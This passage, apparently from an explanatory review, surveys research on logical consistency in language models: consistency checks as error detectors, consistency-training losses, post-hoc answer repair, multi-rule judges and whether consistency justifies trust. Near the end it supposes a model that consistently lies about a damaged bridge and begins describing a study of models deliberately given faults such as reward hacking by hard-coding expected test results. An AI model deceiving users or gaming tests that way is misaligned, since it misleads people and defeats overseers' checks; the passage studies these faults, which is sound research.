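| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 was the best signal on all six tests, but it beat repeating the question by only 0.015 to 0.079. Paraphrases did slightly worse than repetition, perhaps because some changed the meaning of the question. Stated confidence was almost no help in identifying wrong answers.

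A high AUROC doesn't mean that most high-scoring answers are right. On SimpleQA, where the models were usually wrong, C3's average precision in picking out right answers was only 0.389, though this was much better than the 0.151 for stated confidence.

C3, as defined, also fails to detect random guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options has the same distribution of answers with and without the added sentence, so its C3 is 1 even though its individual answers often conflict. Measuring agreement between repeated answers would reveal the guessing.

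### Checking related facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked whether a model's answer is more stable when the model also knows related facts. They began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One question was who served as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). When the prompt contained misleading material, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

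The researchers then built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related questions, for instance about the same person's career. Their neighbour-consistency score is

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p₀ is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares of correct answers to the related ones. If a model always answers the main question correctly but gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

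They tested four models on facts that each model had always answered correctly, and compared the 35% of facts with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. When other agents in the prompt gave misleading answers or information, accuracy fell as follows.

| Model | Fall, high scores | Fall, low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
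| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Neighbour consistency predicts which correct answers a model will keep when it is given misleading information. Self-consistency could not have predicted these differences, because it was perfect for every fact in the test. But the result does not show that neighbour consistency can detect wrong answers, because all the initial answers were right and calculating the score requires knowing the correct answer to every question.

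### Finding mistakes without an answer key

Consistency checks are most useful where nobody can supply the correct answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tried them on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023).

Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues tested 200,000 such positions. The ratings of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of positions, but by more than 0.5 for only 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In each of these, at least one rating must be off by more than 0.25, although no human could say what the right rating is.

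Another rule is that playing the best move should not change a position's rating much. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate, and after it was played, Leela put Black's chance at 0%.

Leela became more consistent when it searched further ahead. Eight times as much search reduced violations by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions to make the violations larger. It found up to nine times as many serious violations as random testing, so a model can make many mistakes even if its violation rate on random examples is low.

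They compared two language models on forecasting questions. The table shows how often each model's violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

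GPT-4 was much more consistent on the first three rules, but only slightly better on the last one, Bayes' rule. Testing more demanding rules may therefore still reveal mistakes after models learn to satisfy simple ones. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large paraphrase violations.

The legal tests had no agreed correct answers. In one, a BERT classifier predicted whether the facts of a case showed a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the classifier weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether suspects should get bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail at first but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

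### When wrong answers are consistent

A model that has learned a misconception will repeat it in every wording and context. *Is This Your Final Answer?* reports a large cluster of questions in MMLU statistics that the models answered wrongly but stably. C3 also worked worst on this test. Paleka and colleagues cite a similar result from Raj and colleagues in 2023, who found little to no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods.

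If misconceptions are common enough, inconsistent answers can be more accurate than consistent ones. When a model breaks the negation rule on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of its two answers is right, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50%. If it breaks the rule on 20 of 100 pairs and is right on only 30 of the 80 consistent pairs, its accuracy on the consistent pairs is 37.5%. A user who trusted only the consistent answers would then be right less often than one who trusted every answer.

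Wrong answers can also go unnoticed when consistency is easy to achieve. In Potash's study, all seven models' probabilities for the possible causes typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, so checking those sums would have missed the conflicts that the residual revealed. Fluri and colleagues think violations were rare in the bail test because each suspect's record had only a few features. A model could apply a simple rule to these features and be consistent, whether or not its decisions were legally correct.

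Errors that affect all the related answers in the same way are the hardest to detect. Suppose a prompt says that careful sources are "almost always" correct, and a model treats this as 80% when the true figure is 95%. If it uses 80% throughout, its direct answer and the answer calculated from its other probabilities will be wrong by the same amount, and the residual will be zero. Such errors may partly explain why answers with residuals of at most 0.1 were still off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, which is about 5 to 10 percentage points near a probability of 50%.

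## How can inconsistency be reduced, and does accuracy improve?

Researchers reduce inconsistency either by training a model on consistency rules or by changing its answers afterwards. Both approaches usually reduce violations of the rules they use. Accuracy often stays the same, but in some experiments it rose or fell by several points, depending mostly on whether the method moved conflicting answers towards the correct one.

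### From a rule to a training loss

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, each meant to lower a number, the loss. The loss must vary gradually with the network's probabilities. A rule such as C(P,H) ↔ C(H,P) is simply true or false, so it doesn't show which small change would help. Li and colleagues solve this by replacing each label in a rule with the network's probability for it, and each logical word with arithmetic. If a and b are the probabilities of A and B, the replacements are:

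| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a |
| A and B | a × b |
| if A, then B | min(1, b/a) |

The product t-norm replaces "and". A t-norm extends "and" from true and false to the numbers in between. "If A, then B" equals 1 when B is at least as probable as A, and decreases as B's probability falls further below A's.

For labelled examples, this gives the standard loss for training classifiers:

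1. A label is the rule ⊤ → Y*. Since ⊤ is always true, its probability is 1, and the value of the rule is min(1, y*/1) = y*, the network's probability for the correct label.
2. The rule should hold for the first example and the second and so on, so the values are multiplied together.
3. Making this product as large as possible is the same as making its negative logarithm, the sum of −log y* over all examples, as small as possible. This sum is the cross-entropy loss.

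The same steps turn the symmetry rule into a loss that needs no labels:

1. The double arrow stands for two arrow rules joined by "and", so its value is min(1, c(H,P)/c(P,H)) × min(1, c(P,H)/c(H,P)), where c is the probability of contradiction.
2. At least one of the two ratios is 1 or more, so that factor equals 1. What remains is the smaller probability divided by the larger.
3. The negative logarithm is |log c(P,H) − log c(H,P)|.

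If the network gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. The loss is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, even if both are wrong.

For the Berlin rule, the loss is max(0, log e(P,H) + log c(H,Z) − log c(P,Z)), where e is the probability of entailment and c is the probability of contradiction. If e(P,H) is 0.9, c(H,Z) is 0.8 and c(P,Z) is 0.3, the loss is log(0.72/0.3), or about 0.88. Training can lower this loss by raising c(P,Z), but also by lowering e(P,H) or c(H,Z).

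The total loss is the cross-entropy plus the symmetry and transitivity losses, each multiplied by a weight λ. Li and colleagues chose these weights based on accuracy on labelled development data. Larger weights significantly reduced that accuracy, so they did not evaluate those models further. Their finding that consistency training does not reduce accuracy therefore partly reflects how they chose the weights.

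A transitivity loss is zero for most random triples of sentences, so training on them corrects nothing. When the model was trained with all the labels, the loss was above zero for only 6.8% of the triples in the first pass. An earlier paper, *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018), avoided this problem by searching for sentences on which the model's predictions break the logical rules. The method edits existing sentences by replacing a word or adding or removing a phrase, and looks for edits that make the violation larger. A language model filters out implausible sentences. Training alternates between finding violations and reducing them.

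The loss is the amount by which the probability of the "if" part exceeds that of the "then" part. The probability of "A and B" is taken to be the smaller of the two probabilities (the Gödel t-norm). Training with this loss did not always improve accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI, but it improved accuracy by up to 79.6% in relative terms on test sets built from rule-breaking examples. Standard test sets were not designed to contain such examples, so they may not show any gain from consistency training.

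### The 2019 results

Li and colleagues first trained BERT on labelled pairs, then trained it again with the consistency losses. For a fair comparison, they also trained another BERT model twice on labels alone. The table shows the results with all the labels, averaged over three runs. Each row adds one type of unlabelled data to the row above.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry ρ | Symmetry τ | Transitivity ρ | Transitivity τ |
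|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, twice | 90.3% | 84.0% | 19.3% | 59.7% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| Plus reversed training pairs | 90.3% | 84.1% | 6.2% | 28.1% | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Plus 100,000 caption pairs | 90.5% | 84.3% | 1.4% | 26.8% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Plus 100,000 caption triples | 90.2% | 84.2% | 1.1% | 25.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% |

The share of pairs that broke the symmetry rule fell from 19.3% to 1.1%, while accuracy on SNLI hardly changed. With only 1% of the labels, the full method reduced symmetry ρ to 7.8%, well below the figure for a model trained on all the labels without consistency losses. But the model trained on 1% of the labels reached only 80.6% accuracy on SNLI, so the consistency losses did not make up for the missing labels.

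Much of the fall in ρ occurred because the model predicted "neutral" more often. In one training run, its neutral answers for the first pair in each triple rose from 60,473 to 83,670 out of 100,000. On the symmetry test, the number of pairs with a predicted contradiction in at least one order fell from 26,803 to 5,327. The symmetry rule therefore applied to about a fifth as many pairs, and where it applied, the model broke it about 2.5 times less often. Together, these changes reduced ρ by a factor of about twelve.

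For the Berlin rule, almost all of the improvement came from the rule applying less often. Its ρ fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, but its τ fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. Dividing ρ by τ shows that the "if" part held for roughly 3,600 triples before consistency training and roughly 400 after. When the model predicted that P entails H and H contradicts Z, it still failed almost half the time to predict that P contradicts Z. Training can make the rule apply less often because lowering the probability of the "if" part is one way to reduce the loss.

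The extra neutral answers may well be right, because the pairs combine random captions on the same topic, and many such captions neither entail nor contradict each other. But nobody labelled these pairs, so the change in accuracy on them is unknown. The symmetry violations prove that at least 8.0% of the answers were wrong before and at least 0.7% after, but a lower minimum does not show that the error rate fell. SNLI accuracy doesn't show whether it fell either, because SNLI's three labels are about equally common. Li and colleagues note that the two test sets together contain only about 7,000 neutral examples, which they consider too few to represent the nearly endless variety of unrelated sentences.

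### Losses that do not depend on how a rule is written

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, object that t-norm losses can change when a rule is rewritten in an equivalent form. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.6. The product t-norm gives "if A, then B" a value of 0.6/0.9, so the loss is 0.41. It gives the equivalent contrapositive, "if not B, then not A", a value of 0.1/0.4, so the loss is 1.39.

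*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) proposes a loss that avoids this problem. If each statement were randomly marked true or false according to the model's probabilities, there would be some probability that the answers satisfied the rule. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the answers break the rule only if A is true and B is false, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The loss is therefore −log 0.64, or about 0.45, however the rule is written.

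The semantic loss has its own drawback, because it treats the answers as independent. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation is coherent, but answers drawn independently from those probabilities would contradict each other 42% of the time, so the loss is −log 0.58, or 0.54. An incoherent model that assigns 0.9 and 0.3 has a lower loss, 0.42. Training on this loss therefore rewards confidence as well as consistency, and could make an uncertain model overconfident. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can bias what a model learns.

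### Hard constraints, penalties and projection

Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine a consistency rule with an ordinary training objective:

- **Hard constraint:** allow only models that satisfy the rule, and choose the one among them that does best on the ordinary objective.
- **Penalty:** add the violations, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary loss. The 2019 training is an example.
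- **Projection:** find the closest set of output probabilities that satisfies the rule, and train the model towards it.

A hard constraint is easy to impose if the network's design can guarantee it. For example, an NLI network could average its contradiction probability over the two orders of each pair, so that the order no longer affects it. It is much harder to guarantee that answers to every possible set of related questions agree. A penalty can encourage this agreement, but it leaves some violations, and someone has to choose its weight, λ.

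Projection can be worked out by hand for a claim and its negation. Suppose a model says yes to the claim with probability 0.9 and yes to the negation with probability 0.6. The consistent answers are yes then no, with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and no then yes, with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Pres and colleagues measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. To get the closest consistent distribution, we rescale these two probabilities to sum to 1, which gives 0.36/0.42 = 0.86 and 0.06/0.42 = 0.14. Its divergence from the model's distribution is −log 0.42, which equals the semantic loss. For rules that are either satisfied or broken, penalising the distance to the projection is therefore the same as using the semantic loss.

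All three methods need the ordinary objective too, because otherwise a model could satisfy many rules by giving the same answer to everything.

Building in a rule can help only if the model would otherwise break it. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports tests of the semantic loss on 18 tasks. On some of them, the original network already satisfied the rules more than 98% of the time. When the rules were equivalent to the correct ones, F1 changed on average by between about zero and +0.02. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. The gains were concentrated in the most constrained tasks. On sudoku, where the original network's outputs were consistent only 11% of the time, F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15.

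### Logical losses for language models

Calanzone and colleagues applied the semantic loss to Macaw, the question-answering model from the sparrow example. They trained it on facts about seven plants and animals and tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 others. The table compares training on labelled facts alone with training on the same facts plus rules, such as "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly". Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the model's answers satisfy, as in the BeliefBank test.

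| Training facts | F1, labels only | F1, with rules | Consistency, labels only | Consistency, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly facts from the "if" parts | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Without any of this training, Macaw had an F1 of 0.81 and a consistency of 0.83. Training on labels alone failed severely in the first row, where the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything because about 90% of the facts are false. The rules prevented this because they add information about the correct answers. For example, the label "an albatross is a bird" and the rule that this implies it can fly together provide a label for "an albatross can fly". Once the model had been trained on most of those labels directly, F1 was slightly lower with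 the rules than without them.

Training a model on one rule can make it follow another less consistently. The next table shows results for LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from 2023. Negation consistency is the share of statements for which the model gives opposite answers to the statement and its negation.

| Rules in training | Factual F1 | Negation consistency | Implication consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
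| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implication | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The model trained on implications was the most accurate, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. A user who asked only positive questions would not have noticed. Adding the negation rule to training fixed most of these contradictions, but F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.75. Even so, the model trained on both rules was much better than the original on all three measures, and also better than LLaMA-2 70B, which is ten times larger.

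### Consistency between languages

A multilingual model can give different answers to a question and its translation. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, train models to agree with themselves across languages without using correct answers. For English and Swahili, the target probability of an English answer y is proportional to

p(y in English) × p(y in Swahili)^β₁,

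where both probabilities come from the original model. The target for Swahili has the same form, with the languages swapped and an exponent of β₂ = 1/β₁. Suppose the model chooses between A and B, and gives A a probability of 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Swahili. With β₁ = 1, the products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B. The target for A is therefore 0.32/0.44, or 0.73, in both languages. The more confident language prevails, so the preferred answer in Swahili changes from B to A.

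Multiplying the probabilities across languages can improve accuracy because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so the product gives more weight to the language in which the model is more likely to be right. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average entropy of the answers was 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on questions it got wrong. Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly across the answers.

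Liu and colleagues trained models on twelve languages together and compared their method with an earlier one, CALM, which trains the model towards the majority answer across languages. Neither method used labels showing which answers were correct. The table shows changes in percentage points on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Consistency measures how similarly the model ranks the possible answers in different languages.

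| Model | Consistency | English accuracy | Other languages | Consistency, CALM | English accuracy, CALM | Other languages, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +10.6 | +4.0 | +9.6 | +4.2 | 0.0 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +7.5 | +7.6 | +3.0 | −2.2 | −5.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +6.5 | +0.9 | +2.5 | +3.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +5.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 |

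Both methods made every model more consistent, but only the new one improved accuracy reliably. Liu and colleagues attribute CALM's drops in accuracy to noisy votes, since a language in which the model's answers are mostly guesses counts as much as one in which it performs well.

Consistency training that links a strong language to a weak one carries the same risk. The researchers trained a model on English and Swahili with three settings of the exponents. The model's consistency before this training was 49.4.

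| Setting | Consistency after training | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (β₁ = 1) | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Swahili mostly fixed (β₁ = 10) | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |
| English mostly fixed (β₁ = 0.1) | 56.6 | About the same | +4.2 points |

Choosing a setting by consistency alone would have had the worst effect on accuracy, because the most consistent setting changed good English answers to match poor Swahili ones.

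Consistency training added almost nothing to accuracy when correct answers were available for training. Liu and colleagues first trained models to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, then applied their consistency method. The second step raised consistency by a further 0.8 to 3.7 points but changed English and non-English accuracy by less than one point each.

### Judges that apply many rules

Developers often use a language model to judge whether another model's reply follows a set of written rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judges give contradictory verdicts when they apply the same rules together and separately. In one case, a chatbot told a user that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke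 a rule against regulated advice when it was given that rule alone, but found no violation when it was given the whole set.

The consistency requirement is that a reply violates a set of rules if it violates any of them. Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 conversations with 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges were inconsistent in about 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and about 40% to 80% with all 57. They were nearly always more lenient when they saw all the rules together.

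Asking the judge for a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced inconsistency for three models but increased it for two others. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-4-31B, rewarding overall verdicts that matched the original model's separate verdicts. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts but only 3.7% of the verdicts on single rules.

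This training could have produced a judge that always reports a violation. If a judge wrongly reported a violation for 2% of rules, independently, then across 57 rules it would report at least one in 68% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The target for most conversations would then be "yes", and a judge that always said yes would get a high reward. Liao and colleagues checked for this, and the trained Gemma model still used all three answers (yes, no and unsure).

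No one knows whether its verdicts became more accurate, because the rules have no agreed correct interpretation. The separate verdicts may be too strict, since one rule can legitimately limit another. Liao and colleagues therefore also tried rewriting the rules while keeping the judge the same. Their two best versions, which stated priorities and exceptions explicitly, changed 17.8% and 21.4% of all conversations from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% from consistent to inconsistent.

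### Repairing answers after prediction

Consistency can also be improved without retraining the model. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) proposes ConCoRD, which uses a natural language inference model to estimate which answers support or contradict each other. A solver then searches for the most compatible set of answers, taking into account the original model's confidence in each.

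In the sparrow example, suppose Macaw gives a probability of 0.95 to "a sparrow is a bird", 0.90 to "a bird has feet" and 0.40 to "a sparrow has feet". Reversing any one of these answers restores consistency. If the penalty for a reversal is the size of the answer's log-odds, the penalties are 2.94, 2.20 and 0.41. The third is the smallest, so the solver correctly accepts that a sparrow has feet. If Macaw had given that statement a probability close to 0, the solver could have reversed a correct answer instead.

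On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised both F1 and consistency by more than eight points for Macaw-Large. In the comparison by Calanzone and colleagues, it reached 0.91 on both measures, while the best model trained with rules reached 0.96 for F1 and 0.99 for consistency. Running the solver also adds time to every use. The test took 3,669 seconds with ConCoRD and 2,405 with the trained model. A solver makes answers consistent only within one batch, so answers from different batches can still conflict.

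Storing the answers helps with this last problem. Kassner and colleagues keep Macaw's earlier answers and run the solver over the whole collection after each new batch. They can also put relevant earlier answers into the prompt when they ask a new question. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) illustrates both steps with ten answers about swallows, four of them wrong. Asking again with related answers in the prompt corrected two errors, and the solver corrected a third. Kassner and colleagues warn that such updates can also introduce new errors.

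Paleka and colleagues tried a similar repair for probabilities, called ArbitrageForecaster. To forecast an event, it generates related questions and asks the model for the probability of each, along with the original. It then treats these probabilities as market prices, computes the coherent values that a trader would move them to, and returns the corrected probability for the original question.

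One round of ArbitrageForecaster does not guarantee consistency. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two forecasts and answers about 0.55 to the original question. It combines the last two and answers about 0.65 to the first paraphrase. Repeating the procedure on its own output brings the answers closer together, but when it combines questions in pairs, each repetition doubles the number of forecasts the model must make.

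The researchers tested up to four repetitions of the correction with GPT-4o-mini. Correcting for a rule made the forecasts more consistent with that rule, most for negation and least for total probability. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together made the forecasts more consistent with both. But the corrections did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

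The dominance theorem guarantees a better total score only for the complete set of corrected answers, but ArbitrageForecaster returns just one answer from each set. Combining the direct answer with less accurate related answers can make it worse, so the lack of improvement in accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Training for accuracy

Training a model to be more accurate can also make it more consistent, because smaller errors limit how far apart its estimates of the same probability can be. OpenForecaster-8B, the forecasting model described earlier, provides a test of this because its training rewarded each forecast only on its own.

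For each question, the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The reward, based on the Brier score, is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q = p, as with any proper score.

At that point the expected reward is p², which is only 0.01 for a guess with a 10% chance of being right. With this reward alone, about 40% of the model's answers were "Unknown", given with almost no confidence. Adding 1 point for every right answer raised the expected reward for such a guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Rewarding only right answers didn't work either, because the stated probabilities became badly calibrated.

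*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports overall improvements in consistency of 44% on the arbitrage metric and 19% on the frequentist metric, for questions about events up to 2028. These figures are much larger than the average falls of 15% and 4% across the ten rules given earlier, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Accuracy training made this model more coherent overall but did not enforce any particular rule, since its violations of the negation rule increased.

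### When accuracy rises, stays flat or falls

For a yes-or-no question and its negation, simple arithmetic shows what determines the effect of a repair. A contradictory pair contains one right answer, and making the pair consistent leaves either two or none. If contradictions occur in a share v of pairs, and the repair keeps the right answer with probability r, accuracy changes by

v × (r − 0.5).

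A repair can remove every contradiction without improving accuracy. If 20% of pairs contain a contradiction, accuracy rises by 5 points when the repair keeps the right answer 75% of the time, stays the same when it chooses at random, and falls by 5 points when it keeps the right answer only 25% of the time.

Accuracy rose where something helped to identify the right answer. In the language experiments, the model's greater confidence when it was right helped, and for Macaw, correct rules combined with a few known facts did. These gains shrank or disappeared when the model had already learned from plenty of correct answers.

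Consistency training left BERT's accuracy about the same in 2019. It mainly changed answers on random captions, which the test sets did not cover. Accuracy also stayed about the same for ArbitrageForecaster, whose related forecasts were apparently no more accurate than the original ones.

Accuracy fell when less reliable answers replaced more reliable ones, as with CALM's majority votes and the training that kept Swahili mostly fixed. It also fell in the 2019 experiments when the consistency losses had too much weight relative to the labels. Li and colleagues suspect that the heavier weights pushed too many answers towards "neutral".

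## Should a more consistent model be trusted more?

Greater consistency is a good reason to trust a model more only if an untrustworthy model would probably have been less consistent. Often this isn't true, because a model can be consistently wrong, and training can remove contradictions without removing errors. In experiments, people who saw an AI contradict itself relied on it less, but they weren't always better at judging when to rely on it.

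Microsoft (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones. By this standard, a warning improves reliance only if it lowers people's acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones.

### Reading conflicting answers

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After giving an initial answer, each participant read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which is correct, or Germany. The researchers generated the passages with GPT-3.5 and edited them to give them similar structures and supporting points.

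People who read conflicting passages rated the AI 0.16 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23) and followed it less often. The table adds up the published counts for participants whose initial answer differed from the AI's and shows how many switched to the answer that most of their passages gave.

| Passages | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agree (one, two or three) | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
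| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Conflicting answers lowered people's reliance on the model by about the same amount whether the majority answer was right or wrong, so in this experiment they did not help people judge when to rely on it. However, the groups were small and everyone answered the same question.

Lee and colleagues also report that inconsistency improved comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations. This result is weaker than it looks because average scores were similar for consistent and conflicting passages, and the benefit appeared only in a regression that also included the share of passages that were right. Passages conflict exactly when some are right and some are wrong. Because the regression treated each share as a separate category, it could not distinguish the effect of conflict from the effect of having both right and wrong passages.

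The number of passages may matter more. Lee and colleagues resampled their data to imitate models with accuracies from 50% to 98%. Two passages improved comprehension at every accuracy level compared with one, while three generally made it worse. Many participants who read three went with the majority. They recommend showing one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate.

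### Contradictions within an explanation

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, along with responses from a fictional AI called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether a response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same final answer as Theta.

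| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources made reliance more accurate, since they raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent one, and 73% of those with none. The contradictions therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining.

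This result can't show whether people would also reject right answers whose explanations contained contradictions, because no explanation for a right answer contained one. The contradictions also occurred naturally rather than being planted by Kim and colleagues, and the three questions where they appeared may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### When lower reliance helps

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with an AI's help, and a visible contradiction makes them less likely to accept its answer by an amount d, whether the answer is right or wrong. If a share p of the AI's answers is right, people lose pd right answers by rejecting good advice and gain (1 − p)d by rejecting bad advice. Their accuracy changes by

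d(1 − 2p).

If acceptance of right and wrong answers drops equally, by d = 0.2, accuracy falls by 16 points when 90% of the answers are right and rises by 8 points when only 30% are. An equal drop therefore helps only if more than half of the answers that come with contradictions are wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, all such answers were wrong, so any drop in acceptance improved accuracy.

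People usually see too few answers to notice most inconsistencies. Someone who asks a question once does not learn that another wording would have produced a different answer. Repetition can also reassure people without good reason. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people worked on questions with ChatGPT, then returned to the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, but they changed only 3 answers. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

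### The argument from consistency to trust

The case for trusting a consistent model more rests on three premises:

1. A consistent model is predictable, so its answers to some questions show how it will answer others.
2. Its answers do not depend on phrasing, so a user's choice of words does not decide what they are told.
3. It has to keep up any error or lie across many related questions, which makes errors and lies easier to discover.

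A model's predictable errors are easier to handle only for people who know about them. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is useful once its owner knows about the error, but misleading until then. A model could also behave the same way in every test and differently in a situation that no test covered. The chess experiments showed that a deliberate search can find many more serious violations than random testing does.

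A model can give the same wrong answer however a question is phrased, for example when it repeats a common misconception. Some differences between requests should also change the answer. Pres and colleagues discuss models that serve groups of users with different values. Such a model should treat users in the same group alike, but it should not impose one group's values on another when they conflict. Consistency is desirable here only if someone has correctly decided which differences are irrelevant.

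The premise about lies matters most for safety. Suppose a model conceals a crack in a bridge. To stay consistent, it must also give false answers about the inspection report, the repair costs and the reason for the speed limit. Each question is another chance for the model to contradict itself, especially in separate chats, where it cannot see its earlier answers.

Greater consistency makes a deceptive model harder to catch. Suppose a bridge is damaged, but a model always describes it as undamaged. Its answers never contradict each other, because the bridge could have been undamaged. The model doesn't need to remember earlier chats, because one simple policy produces all the answers. Only outside evidence, such as an inspection of the bridge, would expose the lie.

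The less often untrustworthy models get good consistency scores, the more a good score should raise trust. Suppose that 80% of models are trustworthy, and that 90% of trustworthy models pass a consistency test but only 30% of untrustworthy ones do. The probability that a model that passes is trustworthy is then 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06), or 92%. If both kinds of model pass equally often, the probability stays at 80%.

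### Consistency training on faulty models

If a model has a fault, consistency training might remove it or make it more stable. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately given one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking:** the model gets a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that contains the expected test results instead of computing them.
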